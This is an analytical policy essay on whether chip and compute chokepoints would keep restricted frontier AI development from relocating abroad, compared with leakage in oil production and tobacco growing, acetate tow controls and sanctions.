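# Whether chip and compute chokepoints make frontier AI harder to relocate than oil or tobacco

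## What it takes to relocate an industry

Displacement occurs when a restricted activity moves to another owner or jurisdiction instead of ending. It commonly follows regulation that applies in only one jurisdiction. When a government closes its cigarette factories or caps its oil wells, demand remains, and producers elsewhere can make up some or all of the lost supply. Cigarette making and oil drilling have moved in this way because many countries have the necessary land, reserves and equipment.

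Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them) may be harder to relocate than oil or tobacco. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies in a few countries make the chips and the machines that print them. If a state restricts frontier AI, a laboratory can send its staff and code abroad, but it still has to obtain chips there. Some writers on AI policy conclude that the countries supplying the chips and machines could stop the work from relocating. Others expect it to leave, as cigarette making and oil drilling have done.

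### How much production moves

Economists who study fossil fuels call the problem leakage. *Partners, Not Rivals*, a climate policy piece from the American research institute Resources for the Future, describes leakage as extra production elsewhere that offsets a cut in domestic production. It is measured as the share of the cut that other producers make up.

A simple model gives its size. Suppose a state removes Q units from the world market. The price rises until extra output elsewhere and smaller purchases together close the gap. Let s be the number of extra units that other producers make for each one-dollar rise in price, and d the number of units that buyers give up for the same dollar. If the price rises by p dollars, then sp + dp = Q. Other producers have added sp units, and dividing that by Q gives the leakage rate:

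L = s / (s + d)

Suppose a state shuts wells that produce 100 barrels a day. If each $1 rise in price leads other countries to pump 10 more barrels and buyers to buy 10 fewer, the price rises by $5, other countries pump 50 more barrels, and leakage is 50 percent. If other countries can add only a tenth of a barrel per dollar, the price rises by about $9.90, they add about one barrel, and leakage is about 1 percent.

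Leakage depends on the ratio of s to d, so a low s does not guarantee low leakage. If both responses are a tenth of a barrel per dollar, leakage is still one half, but the price is far higher. In AI, d may be low too, because developers who badly want chips would give up very few of them as the price climbs. Other producers can do little in the first month after a cut and much more once they have had years to build, so s tends to grow over time.

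Actual estimates are very uncertain. To estimate the effect of retiring high-emission fossil fuel assets, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) took supply and demand responses from the economics literature and ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. They also accounted for the greenhouse gas intensity of the replacement fuel, since a barrel from a dirtier field does more damage than the barrel it replaces. Estimates for AI need a similar correction, because a displaced laboratory that trains one model under looser rules may do harm out of proportion to its share of the world's AI work.

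The model fits chips badly in one respect because, in it, any buyer who offers enough money will find a seller. Export controls legally require companies to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain places or users, so a company may have to turn a buyer away however much the buyer offers. For that buyer, s is zero as long as the control holds.

### The chokepoint claim

A chokepoint is an essential input that only a few suppliers make, that they can withhold, and that nobody can soon replace. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the political use of such inputs "weaponized interdependence". *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration along the AI supply chain, summarises their argument that states with jurisdiction over the central nodes of a global economic network can deny adversaries access (the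 "chokepoint effect") and gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). A supplier state, meaning one with legal power over a concentrated input, could use both powers on chips by refusing a buyer and by learning from order books who is trying to build a large cluster.

Akimitsu also gives a reason to expect more damage from suppliers refusing to sell than from higher prices. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a metal accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price makes the chip 0.1 percent more expensive to produce, while losing the metal altogether stops production.

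Applied to a restriction on frontier AI, the claim that chips would prevent displacement rests on five premises:

1. The displaced project needs the input.
2. Few suppliers make it.
3. No substitute will arrive in time.
4. The suppliers can detect and refuse the buyers in question.
5. The suppliers will refuse together.

All five conditions have to hold at once for the particular buyer. A start-up on an island and a government with its own chip factories have very different chances of meeting them.

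Several writers have made versions of this claim. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation that goes into AI systems and argues that "verification and enforcement are feasible through the existing supply chain" because only a handful of companies make the hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that concentration "makes monitoring and controlling the production of new AI chips tractable". *The Compute Bloc* (Gretzinger), a personal essay labelled as speculative, explicitly compares compute with oil, arguing that geology scattered oil widely, whereas "compute is manufactured; a supply chain decides who has it".

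Gretzinger also argues that this concentration will outlast that of any oilfield, since a country may discover oil but must build a leading-edge chip factory, which takes many years and tens of billions of dollars. Akimitsu's work on minerals suggests otherwise. In every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu found concentration lowest in the ground and highest at the refinery, and concluded that industrial policy can change the concentration in refining because people built it. The same reasoning applies to chip factories, since a country can try to create a chip industry but can't create oil deposits. Gretzinger's argument, and with it the third premise, therefore depends on how long creating a chip industry takes.

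Advocates of an international halt also claim less than the five premises require. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose researchers want governments to be able to stop superintelligence development, and contributed to its draft treaty. In that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the concentrated supply chain to help governments that have already agreed on limits check on one another. They do not expect it to keep other developers from catching up if one country pauses alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in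 a couple of years.

Opponents of a ban expect much faster movement. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece against a petition to prohibit superintelligence, predicts that research would "migrate to less-regulated corners of the globe". It names China, North Korea, Iran, criminal organisations and terrorist groups as likely beneficiaries. The piece does not discuss where any of them would get chips, which the chokepoint claim depends on. China can make some of its own chips, but a criminal group working from leaked code cannot.

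### What suppliers can see and refuse

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the fourth premise. It compares compute, the processing capacity developers use to train and run AI models, with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. It argues that compute differs from these because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

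Detectability means that outsiders can find large-scale AI work through its physical footprint. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that a leading AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Amazon's cloud business had announced a 20,000-chip cluster that would need more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Buildings this large require permits and power connections, and they show up in satellite images. But an owner could place one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models its occupants are training.

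Sastry and colleagues describe chips as excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, in the last resort by unplugging it. A chip also has finite capacity, so one user's computation displaces another's. Code has neither property once it is public, and they cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. But once a manufacturer delivers a chip, it loses control over who uses it. The owner of a data centre may then rent its chips over a network to a customer the manufacturer would have refused, an arrangement known as remote access.

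Quantifiability means that regulators can count chips and measure each one's operations per second, memory and connection speed. Analysts often convert different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the rated speed of one H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip with twice that rated speed counts as two. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, so two clusters with the same H100e total may perform quite differently on a training run.

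The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the paper calculates that they would need around a week for a training run of 10^22 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would take the same chips nearly two years, or 1,600 chips about a week. Models near the state of the art in August 2025 were trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations. Barnett puts the requirement for frontier training at 10,000 or 100,000 chips. At the 2025 price, 10,000 chips would cost more than $300 million, excluding buildings and power.

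Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none. These ratings are expert judgements. The gap is widest for data, which they rate low on both detectability and supply chain concentration. They also rate a finished model low on detectability, and Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a single cluster of only a few. A chokepoint in chips can therefore obstruct the development of new frontier models far better than it can obstruct the use of existing ones.

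### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at Nvidia, or at its American competitor AMD, design an AI chip's circuits with specialised software and send the design to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. There, lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest features, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Machines using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light print coarser features, though repeated exposures can produce finer ones. The factory repeats this printing many times and uses other tools to add layers of material, etch parts of them away and clean the surface.

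The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers in South Korea and the United States supply. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. Server makers mount the packaged chips in racks, and cloud companies and AI developers install them by the thousand in data centres.

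The table combines market shares from Akimitsu, mostly for 2025, with firms named in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) and in the two studies already cited.

| Step | Leading firms | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% for the top three |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | About 86% |
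| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Fabrication equipment overall | ASML; Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% for the top five |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan) | 90% for the top five |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 100% for the three; about 57% for the largest |
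| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63% for the top three |

Akimitsu takes the figure for Taiwan from a study published in 2021, so it is older than it looks. Single shares are less clear than the general pattern, which is that chipmaking is more concentrated than cloud computing. Akimitsu scores each market on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of its firms, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. American antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. A government therefore has more leverage over AI developers through the makers of chips and tools than through cloud companies.

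A high market share does not by itself make a chokepoint. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to lesser-known chip inputs, uses data from around 2021 and gives Japan 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, which move wafers around a factory. But these machines are fairly simple, and five other countries, including China, already make them. Rapid thermal processing tools are a better candidate because American firms held 90 percent of that market and chipmakers need the tools at several stages of fabrication. Lin also doubts that American dominance in design software can hold as well as dominance in equipment, because software and intellectual property are easier to transfer.

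Lin's survey, which is also relevant to the fifth premise, found that Japanese firms made 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and two American firms made all of the electrochemical coating tools. If one country controls an input that nobody else can supply, it can stop a new factory by withholding that input. Suppliers have to act together only when a buyer could switch between them, as with memory from South Korea or the United States, or DUV machines from ASML or its Japanese competitor Nikon.

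China also has leverage over the countries that might want to restrict AI. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Akimitsu recounts that China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. A country that refuses to sell chips to China risks losing the inputs that China supplies.

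### Four destinations

The places to which frontier AI might move differ mainly in which of the premises they put under strain.

The chokepoint claim is strongest for a small laboratory in a permissive state. It cannot make its own chips, its host has no industry to support it, and supplier states can turn it away without diplomatic consequences. It might still get enough compute by buying chips through intermediaries or renting capacity abroad without being noticed, and it would need fewer chips as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 at the slowest rate and fewer than 30 at the fastest. That range is wide enough to support almost any forecast, and the frontier would also have advanced wherever development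 continued. Still, a laboratory held two years behind the frontier could move beyond today's level of capability.

A rich state without a chip industry can place large orders openly, build the data centres and power them. According to Gretzinger, it cannot make the chips, because a leading-edge factory would take a decade and would still depend on imported lithography. Gretzinger sees one form of leverage for such a state in the size of its market, since chip and AI companies need large markets to repay their investment. The European Union is the main example. Barnett warns that states expecting a prohibition could also stockpile compute beforehand. Stockpiling helps a buyer more with chips than with oil, because a refinery uses up its crude within weeks and a chip keeps working for years after the supplier stops selling. Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than to find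 chips already sold.

The second and third premises are doubtful for a rival with its own chip industry, at present China, because it may become the alternative supplier. Chinese laboratories already develop advanced models and would carry on, so a restriction in the United States could lose much of its effect even if no researcher or company moved. In Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68. This count shows that China has a large industry of its own, but it is a weaker guide to who is ahead because it treats leading and middling models alike.

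The remaining destination is a supplier state. If the United States restricted frontier AI and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or the Netherlands did not, a laboratory could move to a country that can use its own chips, memory or lithography machines as leverage. None of these countries makes everything. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose customers also need American and Japanese tools. The other suppliers could therefore in principle cut off one of their group, but they would be cutting off an ally and disrupting their own supply chain. Scher and colleagues seek an agreed solution for Taiwan, which accepts international nuclear inspections although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and which could accept inspections of chip production on similar terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers shared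 export controls among the members of an agreement and finds them hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break away. If that country were the United States, home to Nvidia and the three largest cloud companies, the others could withhold memory and new machines, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

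## Tobacco: widely grown leaf and one concentrated input

Farmers grow tobacco in too many countries for all of them to plausibly agree to stop, so no group of states could use leaf as a chokepoint. *The tobacco growing industry* (Freeman and Bayly, 2019) cites an estimate that at least 124 countries grew tobacco in 2015, on more than 4.3 million hectares. But most cigarettes have filters, and a handful of chemical companies make the fibre used in nearly all of those filters. Governments have not used that fibre to cap cigarette production, and their reasons bear on whether they would use chips to restrict AI.

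### Where the leaf grows

Chinese farmers grew about 2.3 million tonnes of tobacco in 2023, Indian farmers 770,000 and Brazilian farmers 683,000, according to Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) figures reproduced by Adda247, an Indian education site. Indonesia and Zimbabwe grew just under 240,000 tonnes each, and the United States 196,000. The world crop was about 5.9 million tonnes in 2024, according to the French National Committee Against Smoking's *The WHO warns of the spread of tobacco cultivation in Africa* (2026). China's 2023 crop equals about 39 percent of that total, India's 13 percent and Brazil's 12 percent.

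Leaf growing scores roughly 1,850 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index when measured by country, just enough to count as highly concentrated. China accounts for about 1,500 of those points, and its growers mainly supply Chinese factories (Mirza, Rodriguez-Iglesias and Blecher, 2019, *Why Tobacco Control Doesn't Hurt Farmers*). If China refused to sell to a buyer, that buyer could turn to dozens of other countries, and farmers can plant and harvest a new crop within a year. Even Italy, the 23rd largest producer, grew about 34,000 tonnes in 2024, enough for nearly 50 billion cigarettes if each holds 0.7 grams of leaf (production figure from the European Minor Uses Coordination Facility's *CEG Tobacco*).

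Production can also move quickly. In 1999, American farmers grew 527,720 tonnes and Brazilian farmers 498,400, according to the USDA's *World's Leading Unmanufactured Tobacco Producing, Trading and Consuming Countries* (2003). A later edition of the same table forecast 357,612 tonnes for the United States and 757,075 for Brazil in 2004. Brazil's output had fallen to 442,345 tonnes in 2001, so the forecast implied growth of about 70 percent in three years. The American crop had shrunk further by 2023, to 196,000 tonnes, although the FAO and the USDA weigh leaf slightly differently.

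Southern and eastern Africa gained major producers too. Down To Earth's *Area under tobacco cultivation in Africa rose over 3% in 6 yrs* lists only Malawi and Zimbabwe as major producers there in 1995. By 2018, Zambia, Tanzania and Mozambique together grew about 44 percent of the continent's leaf. Between 2012 and 2024, world production fell by 18.8 percent while Africa's rose by 8.61 percent, according to WHO's *Status of tobacco production and trade in Africa*.

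These shifts show that other countries can expand production, but bans did not cause them, so they do not measure leakage. Mirza and colleagues attribute the movement to trade liberalisation, cheap labour, looser regulation and government support in poorer countries, and to weaker support for growers in the United States and the European Union. Australia came closer to a deliberate exit. Its government removed tariffs and local-content rules in the 1990s and later helped buy out the remaining growers. By 2017 nobody held a valid licence to grow tobacco there. Freeman and Bayly report that manufacturers replaced the domestic crop with cheaper imported leaf. At their peak, Australian growers had sold nearly 16,000 tonnes a year, less than half of what Italy grows now, so other countries could easily replace their crop.

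### What a cigarette factory needs

Four inputs are essential to cigarettes and have few other uses, according to *Evidence-based research (Articles 6.5 and 13.2 of the Protocol)* (2025), a report by the secretariat of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC), the main international tobacco treaty. The table summarises the report's findings on each input.

| Input | Suppliers | Obstacle to control |
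|---|---|---|
| Tobacco leaf | Millions of small farms; a few large processors | Too many growers to supervise closely |
| Making and packing machines | Few makers of new machines | A large second-hand market |
| Cigarette paper | A few international manufacturers | Easier to replace than filters; few legal controls |
| Filters, mostly of acetate tow | A small number of global companies make the tow | Regulation usually starts only when tow becomes a filter |

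A factory also needs packaging, spare parts, and the tapes, bands and blades that its machines wear out. In *Controlling inputs of cigarette production*, Männistö and Hintsa (2023) recommend that customs officers concentrate on inputs with no substitute, no other use, few suppliers and a customs code of their own. Philip Morris International, a cigarette company with a commercial interest in stopping counterfeits, funded the study.

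Cigarette-making equipment is cheap compared with what it can earn. In March 2026, the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) announced that Italian police had seized a clandestine factory near Verona that could make up to 4 million cigarettes a day. EPPO's *Investigation Grey Cloud* (2026) values the site at over €2 million and its potential profit at €700,000 a day. On those estimates, three days at full output would cover the value of the site. HMRC's *£130m illegal tobacco factory smashed* reports that a hidden two-storey factory in Britain cost more than £1 million to set up and that officers needed nine lorries to remove the machinery. Ma's *Hong Kong customs makes first bust of illicit cigarette factory* reports a production line with machinery worth HK$2.5 million, or about US$320,000. By comparison, the chips for frontier training cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

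New cigarette machines come from few manufacturers, so governments could monitor them at the source. Used machines are much harder to track, because a factory that closes or modernises can sell its old equipment, and each resale puts another owner between the manufacturer and the current user. WHO FCTC describes further gaps in the countries whose officials it interviewed. One country requires licences for complete machines but not for parts, which buyers can easily order online. Another allows confiscated machines to be exported under supervision instead of destroyed. Officials in a third said that equipment has become cheaper and more compact, which makes it easier to divert.

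Criminal groups also supply the machines together with people who can run them. FinChannel reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, and member states set up a taskforce in 2018 against groups that supply illicit factories with tobacco, machinery, skilled workers and other materials. Spanish police found ten Ukrainian workers living in one such factory in early 2023, according to Reuters' *Illicit tobacco factories on the rise in Europe*.

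### Acetate tow

Acetate tow is a band of fine, crimped fibres. Chemical companies treat cellulose from wood pulp with acetic anhydride to produce flakes of cellulose acetate. They dissolve the flakes in acetone, force the solution through tiny holes and evaporate the solvent, leaving thousands of filaments, which they gather, crimp and pack into bales. A filter maker then spreads the tow, sprays it with the plasticiser triacetin to bond the fibres, wraps it in paper and cuts it into rods.

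Wood pulp and acetone are ordinary commodities, and the chemistry is old. A newcomer would have more difficulty building an integrated plant. IHS Markit's *Acetic Anhydride* (2023) reports that American producers of cellulose acetate and related products make most of the acetic anhydride used in the country for their own consumption. They obtain much of it by recovering acetic acid from the acetate process. A company without that recovery equipment would have to buy more of its chemicals from others. GlobalInfoResearch's *Global Acetate Tow (Cellulose Acetate Tow) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* (2026) forecasts that the market the company would be entering will shrink by 7.8 percent a year.

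The main makers of acetate tow for cigarette filters are Celanese and Eastman in the United States, Daicel in Japan and the Swiss-based company Cerdia. China's state tobacco monopoly, the China National Tobacco Corporation, has joint ventures with Celanese, Eastman and Daicel. QYResearch's *Global Cigarette Filter Acetate Tow Market* estimates that five producers took about 90 percent of revenue in 2023, which makes the tow market about as concentrated as the market for silicon wafers used in chips.

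Customs officials can also identify tow more easily than many other chemicals. It has its own international customs code and, according to the WHO FCTC, almost no use outside cigarettes, whereas many industries use the cellulose acetate it is made from. Finished filter rods are harder to trace because, according to Männistö and Hintsa, traders commonly declare them under a broad code that also covers swabs.

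### What the Protocol requires

The parties to the tobacco convention adopted the *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (WHO FCTC, 2012) in Seoul on 12 November 2012, and it took effect on 25 September 2018. The Protocol targets smuggling and unlicensed production, so a licensed factory may legally make as many cigarettes as its government permits.

The protocol's rules on manufacturing equipment are fairly strict. Article 6 requires parties to ban making, importing or exporting the machines without a licence. Licence holders must report when they acquire or dispose of equipment, and officials must supervise its destruction. Article 7 adds a duty to check customers. One country that makes and exports cigarette machines now requires a permit even to possess one. Anyone who breaks this rule knowing that the machine will be used for tax evasion faces up to four years in prison.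 According to the longer WHO FCTC supplement to the secretariat's report, the country's officials dismantled between six and ten illicit factories a year from 2021 to 2023 and decided that licensing machines would cost less than relying on raids alone.

The Protocol was much weaker on tow. Article 6.5 required the parties to commission research, five years after the Protocol took effect, into whether any "key inputs" are essential to making tobacco products and can be identified and effectively controlled. The parties then had to "consider appropriate action", but the article did not itself restrict tow or any other material. They adopted a plan for the research in February 2024, and the secretariat reported in July 2025.

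The WHO FCTC supplement draws on a literature review and interviews with officials from Brazil, France, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Panama, the Philippines, Poland and Türkiye. It found few rules on filters and paper. Countries that regulated filters generally did so from filter production onward and not at earlier stages, although one monitored purchases and stocks of tow. The supplement nevertheless concludes that the chosen inputs "can be effectively controlled".

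That conclusion is stronger than its evidence. The eight governments volunteered, and the researchers chose them partly for the variety of their controls. The case studies describe permits, inspections and record-keeping, but do not compare illicit production before and after a country introduced them. They support the claim that a government can keep track of tow, but do not establish that tracking it reduces illicit production.

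On 26 November 2025, the parties responded by creating a working group. WHO FCTC's *Evidence-based research (Article 6.5 of the Protocol)* (2025) asks the group to present conclusions and, where appropriate, recommendations at the parties' next session. Thirteen years after adopting the Protocol, the parties had not agreed on any control specific to tow.

### Why governments have not capped tow

A cap on tow would limit filtered cigarettes more directly than cigarettes as a whole. Manufacturers can make unfiltered ones, which need somewhat more leaf because tobacco fills the space a filter would take up. Experts advising the tobacco convention have considered a ban on filters, and WHO FCTC's *Compilation of information briefs on forward-looking tobacco control measures* includes one among its proposals. Counterfeiters have less freedom to leave the filter out because they have to imitate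 an existing brand.

Manufacturers have tried replacing acetate tow with polypropylene, but it tolerates heat less well and spoils the flavour, according to *Cellulose Acetate Tow Global Market Insights 2026, Analysis and Forecast to 2031*. The report puts acetate's share of the cigarette filter market at more than 98 percent, but that share shows what manufacturers prefer when tow is freely available. If supply were tightly capped, many would probably accept a worse filter before they stopped production. Tow therefore meets the chokepoint claim's condition of few suppliers much better than its condition that no substitute will arrive in time.

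Monitoring cost explains less, because inspectors would have only a small number of tow plants to visit and could compare a cigarette factory's purchases with its declared output. Suppose a filter uses a tenth of a gram of tow. A tonne would then make 10 million filters, and a factory that bought a tonne but declared 6 million filtered cigarettes would have to account for the other 400 kilograms. Philippine tax officials already make this kind of comparison, using factories' reports on tow, paper, leaf and finished cigarettes.

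Deciding which buyers to refuse is difficult. Männistö and Hintsa describe factories that hold valid licences and obey local law while making cigarettes for smugglers to sell abroad, and a tow company can legally supply such a factory. Filters create another gap, because one country in the secretariat's study allows domestic sales only to licensed cigarette producers but requires no licence for exports.

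Tow companies have tried to screen customers themselves, with disputed results. In *Towing the Line*, a talk at a Canadian think tank, Neumann (2014) alleged that they oversupplied the market and sold to illicit manufacturers in huge numbers. The industry had introduced a "Know Your Customer" certificate in 2005, but Neumann called it neither transparent nor enforceable. Sellers had little commercial reason to turn buyers away in a shrinking market. In Tobacco Reporter's *Ready to bloom*, an Eastman executive said the industry was using about 80 to 85 percent of its capacity after demand fell between 2011 and 2016. If every plant ran at that rate, competitors could replace the entire output of a company with 15 to 20 percent of total capacity.

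Lack of political will best explains the absence of a cap. Governments license and tax cigarette factories, and the Protocol's research presents input controls as a way to improve tax collection. Even this narrower aim has had weak support. *MOP4 at a glance* (2025), published by the campaign group GATC before that year's session, complained of low implementation and noted that 17 parties were behind on their contributions. In March 2026, WHO Africa (2026) described Uganda, one of Africa's five largest leaf producers, as one of eight countries still moving towards membership. The United States, home to Celanese and Eastman, never ratified the parent convention and so cannot join the Protocol.

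Governments that did want a cap would also need China's cooperation. If the United States and Japan cut tow sales, the joint ventures in China could keep supplying Chinese cigarette factories, which made 42.6 percent of the world's cigarettes in 2016, according to Mirza and colleagues. The state company that owns those factories is also a partner in the joint ventures.

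## Oil: reserves in many countries, and sanctions that leak

Fewer countries produce oil than grow tobacco, but no country dominates oil production as China dominates tobacco leaf. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 84 oil-producing countries, which account for 98 percent of world output. The five largest producers in 2025, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Iran, pumped half of the world's crude, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Crude production by country scores about 720 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, well under half the score for tobacco leaf.

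### Who has the oil

Oil still in the ground is less evenly spread. S&P Global's *OPEC nudges up global oil reserves estimate, despite capex fears* (2025) reports that members of OPEC, the exporters' organisation that coordinates production, held 79 percent of proven reserves at the end of 2024. That share is out of date because the United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC on 1 May 2026. OPEC's count also excludes Canada's oil sands, which hold most of Canada's oil. The table gives the shares with and without the UAE and the oil sands. The output figures for OPEC come from EIA's *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026), and the world total that includes Canada comes from Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas gas reserves* (2025).

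| Measure | OPEC with the UAE | OPEC without the UAE | Five largest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude output, 2025 | 35% | 31% | 50% |
| Proven reserves, OPEC's count | 79% | 72% | 66% |
| Proven reserves, including Canada's oil sands | 70% | 64% | 62% |

Oil reserves give a country little leverage until it can pump them. Venezuela has the largest reserves in the world, about 19 percent of the global total by OPEC's count, but produced just over 1 percent of the world's crude in 2025. At that rate its reserves would last nearly 800 years. Al Majalla's *Venezuela tops global oil reserve rankings* attributes the decline in its output to sanctions, underinvestment and mismanagement. The United States has less than 3 percent of the world's reserves but pumps 16 percent of its crude.

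Reserve figures are also less reliable than they look. Proven reserves are the oil that companies can expect to recover profitably with existing technology, so they change with the price of oil. American reserves fell by 3.9 percent in 2023 because oil became cheaper. Oil & Gas Journal relies on governments for its figures, and many governments do not update theirs every year.

### Moving output without moving the field

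Oil fields cannot move, so relocation in oil means that investment and output shift to other fields or that another owner takes over the same field. Between 2015 and 2025, American crude output rose from 9.4 million to 13.6 million barrels a day and Brazil's from 2.4 million to 3.8 million. Guyana, which produced no oil in 2015, reached 716,000 barrels a day. Over the same decade, Venezuela's output fell by about 60 percent and Britain's by about a third. When ExxonMobil left the Sakhalin-1 project in Russia's Far East in 2022, the Russian government transferred the project to a new Russian operator.

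Oil companies may relocate very little in response to taxes. Ahlvik and colleagues studied 84 changes in production taxes between 2000 and 2019 and compared how the same companies behaved in countries with different tax changes. They found that a tax increase of one percentage point reduced exploration spending by 2.6 percent, but found no evidence that companies shifted the work to other countries. Of the 4,274 companies in their data, 3,610 operated in only one country. Oil production can still shift abroad without any company relocating, because a higher oil price gives companies already working elsewhere a reason to drill. This differs from a frontier AI laboratory moving its own staff and code abroad.

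### How much of a cut other producers replace

Economists usually write the leakage formula with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in supply or demand when the price changes by 1 percent:

L = η / (η − ε)

Here η is the supply elasticity and ε the demand elasticity, which is negative because buyers purchase less at a higher price.

Prest and colleagues apply this formula to retired oil fields in simulations. In their central estimates, the net reduction is 40 to 50 percent of the retired oil's life-cycle emissions. In one example, they retire a barrel from Canada's oil sands, which causes about 650 kilograms of emissions, and assume that other oil sands supply the replacement. The net reduction is 280 kilograms. Since the two barrels are about equally dirty, this implies leakage of about 57 percent. The 95 percent range for the reduction is 90 to 460 kilograms, which corresponds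 to leakage of roughly 30 to 85 percent.

These estimates contradict the argument, made by supporters of American drilling, that domestic limits achieve nothing because other producers replace every lost barrel. Leakage would reach 100 percent only if buyers ignored the price completely or other producers supplied unlimited oil at the current price. Nearly 99 percent of the 1.53 million simulations by Prest and colleagues produced a net fall in emissions.

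Ahlvik and colleagues show how leakage grows over time. They combined their estimates of company behaviour with the extraction costs of individual fields, then modelled an extra 20-percentage-point tax on oil production in the rich countries of the OECD. In the model, producers elsewhere replaced 16 to 37 percent of the lost output in the first five years and 58 to 82 percent by the end of the century. Over the whole period, leakage was 47 to 73 percent. The lower figures assume a demand elasticity of −0.5 and the higher figures −0.2.

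Working backwards through the formula gives a rough idea of why the estimates rise. In the first five years, a 1 percent increase in price raises output outside the OECD by about 0.1 percent of world supply. By 2100, the same increase raises it by 0.7 to 0.9 percent of world supply. The early response is small because existing conventional wells barely respond to price and companies need years to find and develop new fields.

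Demand can also adjust over time. Ahlvik and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out consumers' growing ability to find substitutes, so actual leakage may be lower. The oil shocks of the 1970s suggest that this omission matters. World oil consumption grew by 7.8 percent a year before 1973 but by only 2.2 percent a year between the first shock and the second. It fell after 1979 and took ten years to recover.

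### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 a war removed far more oil from the market than any climate policy has. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February, Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing governments, put the largest drop in world supply at 16 million barrels a day, according to TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026).

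Producers elsewhere could replace only a small part of the loss. Libnanews' *Oil* (2026) reports an IEA forecast that the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Guyana will together add 1.6 million barrels a day in 2026, while world supply still falls by 4.8 million. The additions would offset about a quarter of the 6.4 million barrels a day lost in other countries. But the five countries added about 1.8 million barrels a day in 2025, before the war, so higher prices may explain little of their growth in 2026. Prices may have a larger effect than this suggests if growth would have slowed without the war.

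Much of the world's idle oil capacity was in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which depend on the Strait of Hormuz for much of their exports. In 2025, the two countries could together have pumped about 3 million barrels a day more than they did. They avoided some of the damage by piping oil to the ports of Yanbu, on the Red Sea, and Fujairah, just outside the strait. Exports from the two ports rose from 4.1 million barrels a day in February to 7.8 million in June, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026). Houthi attacks in the Red Sea then reduced them to 5.5 million in August.

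By October, Gulf exports had recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day, still 26 percent below their pre-war level, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). North Sea crude fell from $136 a barrel in early October to about $93 in mid-November. Stocks and lower consumption had absorbed much of the shortage. World stocks fell by 462 million barrels during the war, and the IEA expects consumption in 2026 to be 2.7 million barrels a day lower than in 2025.

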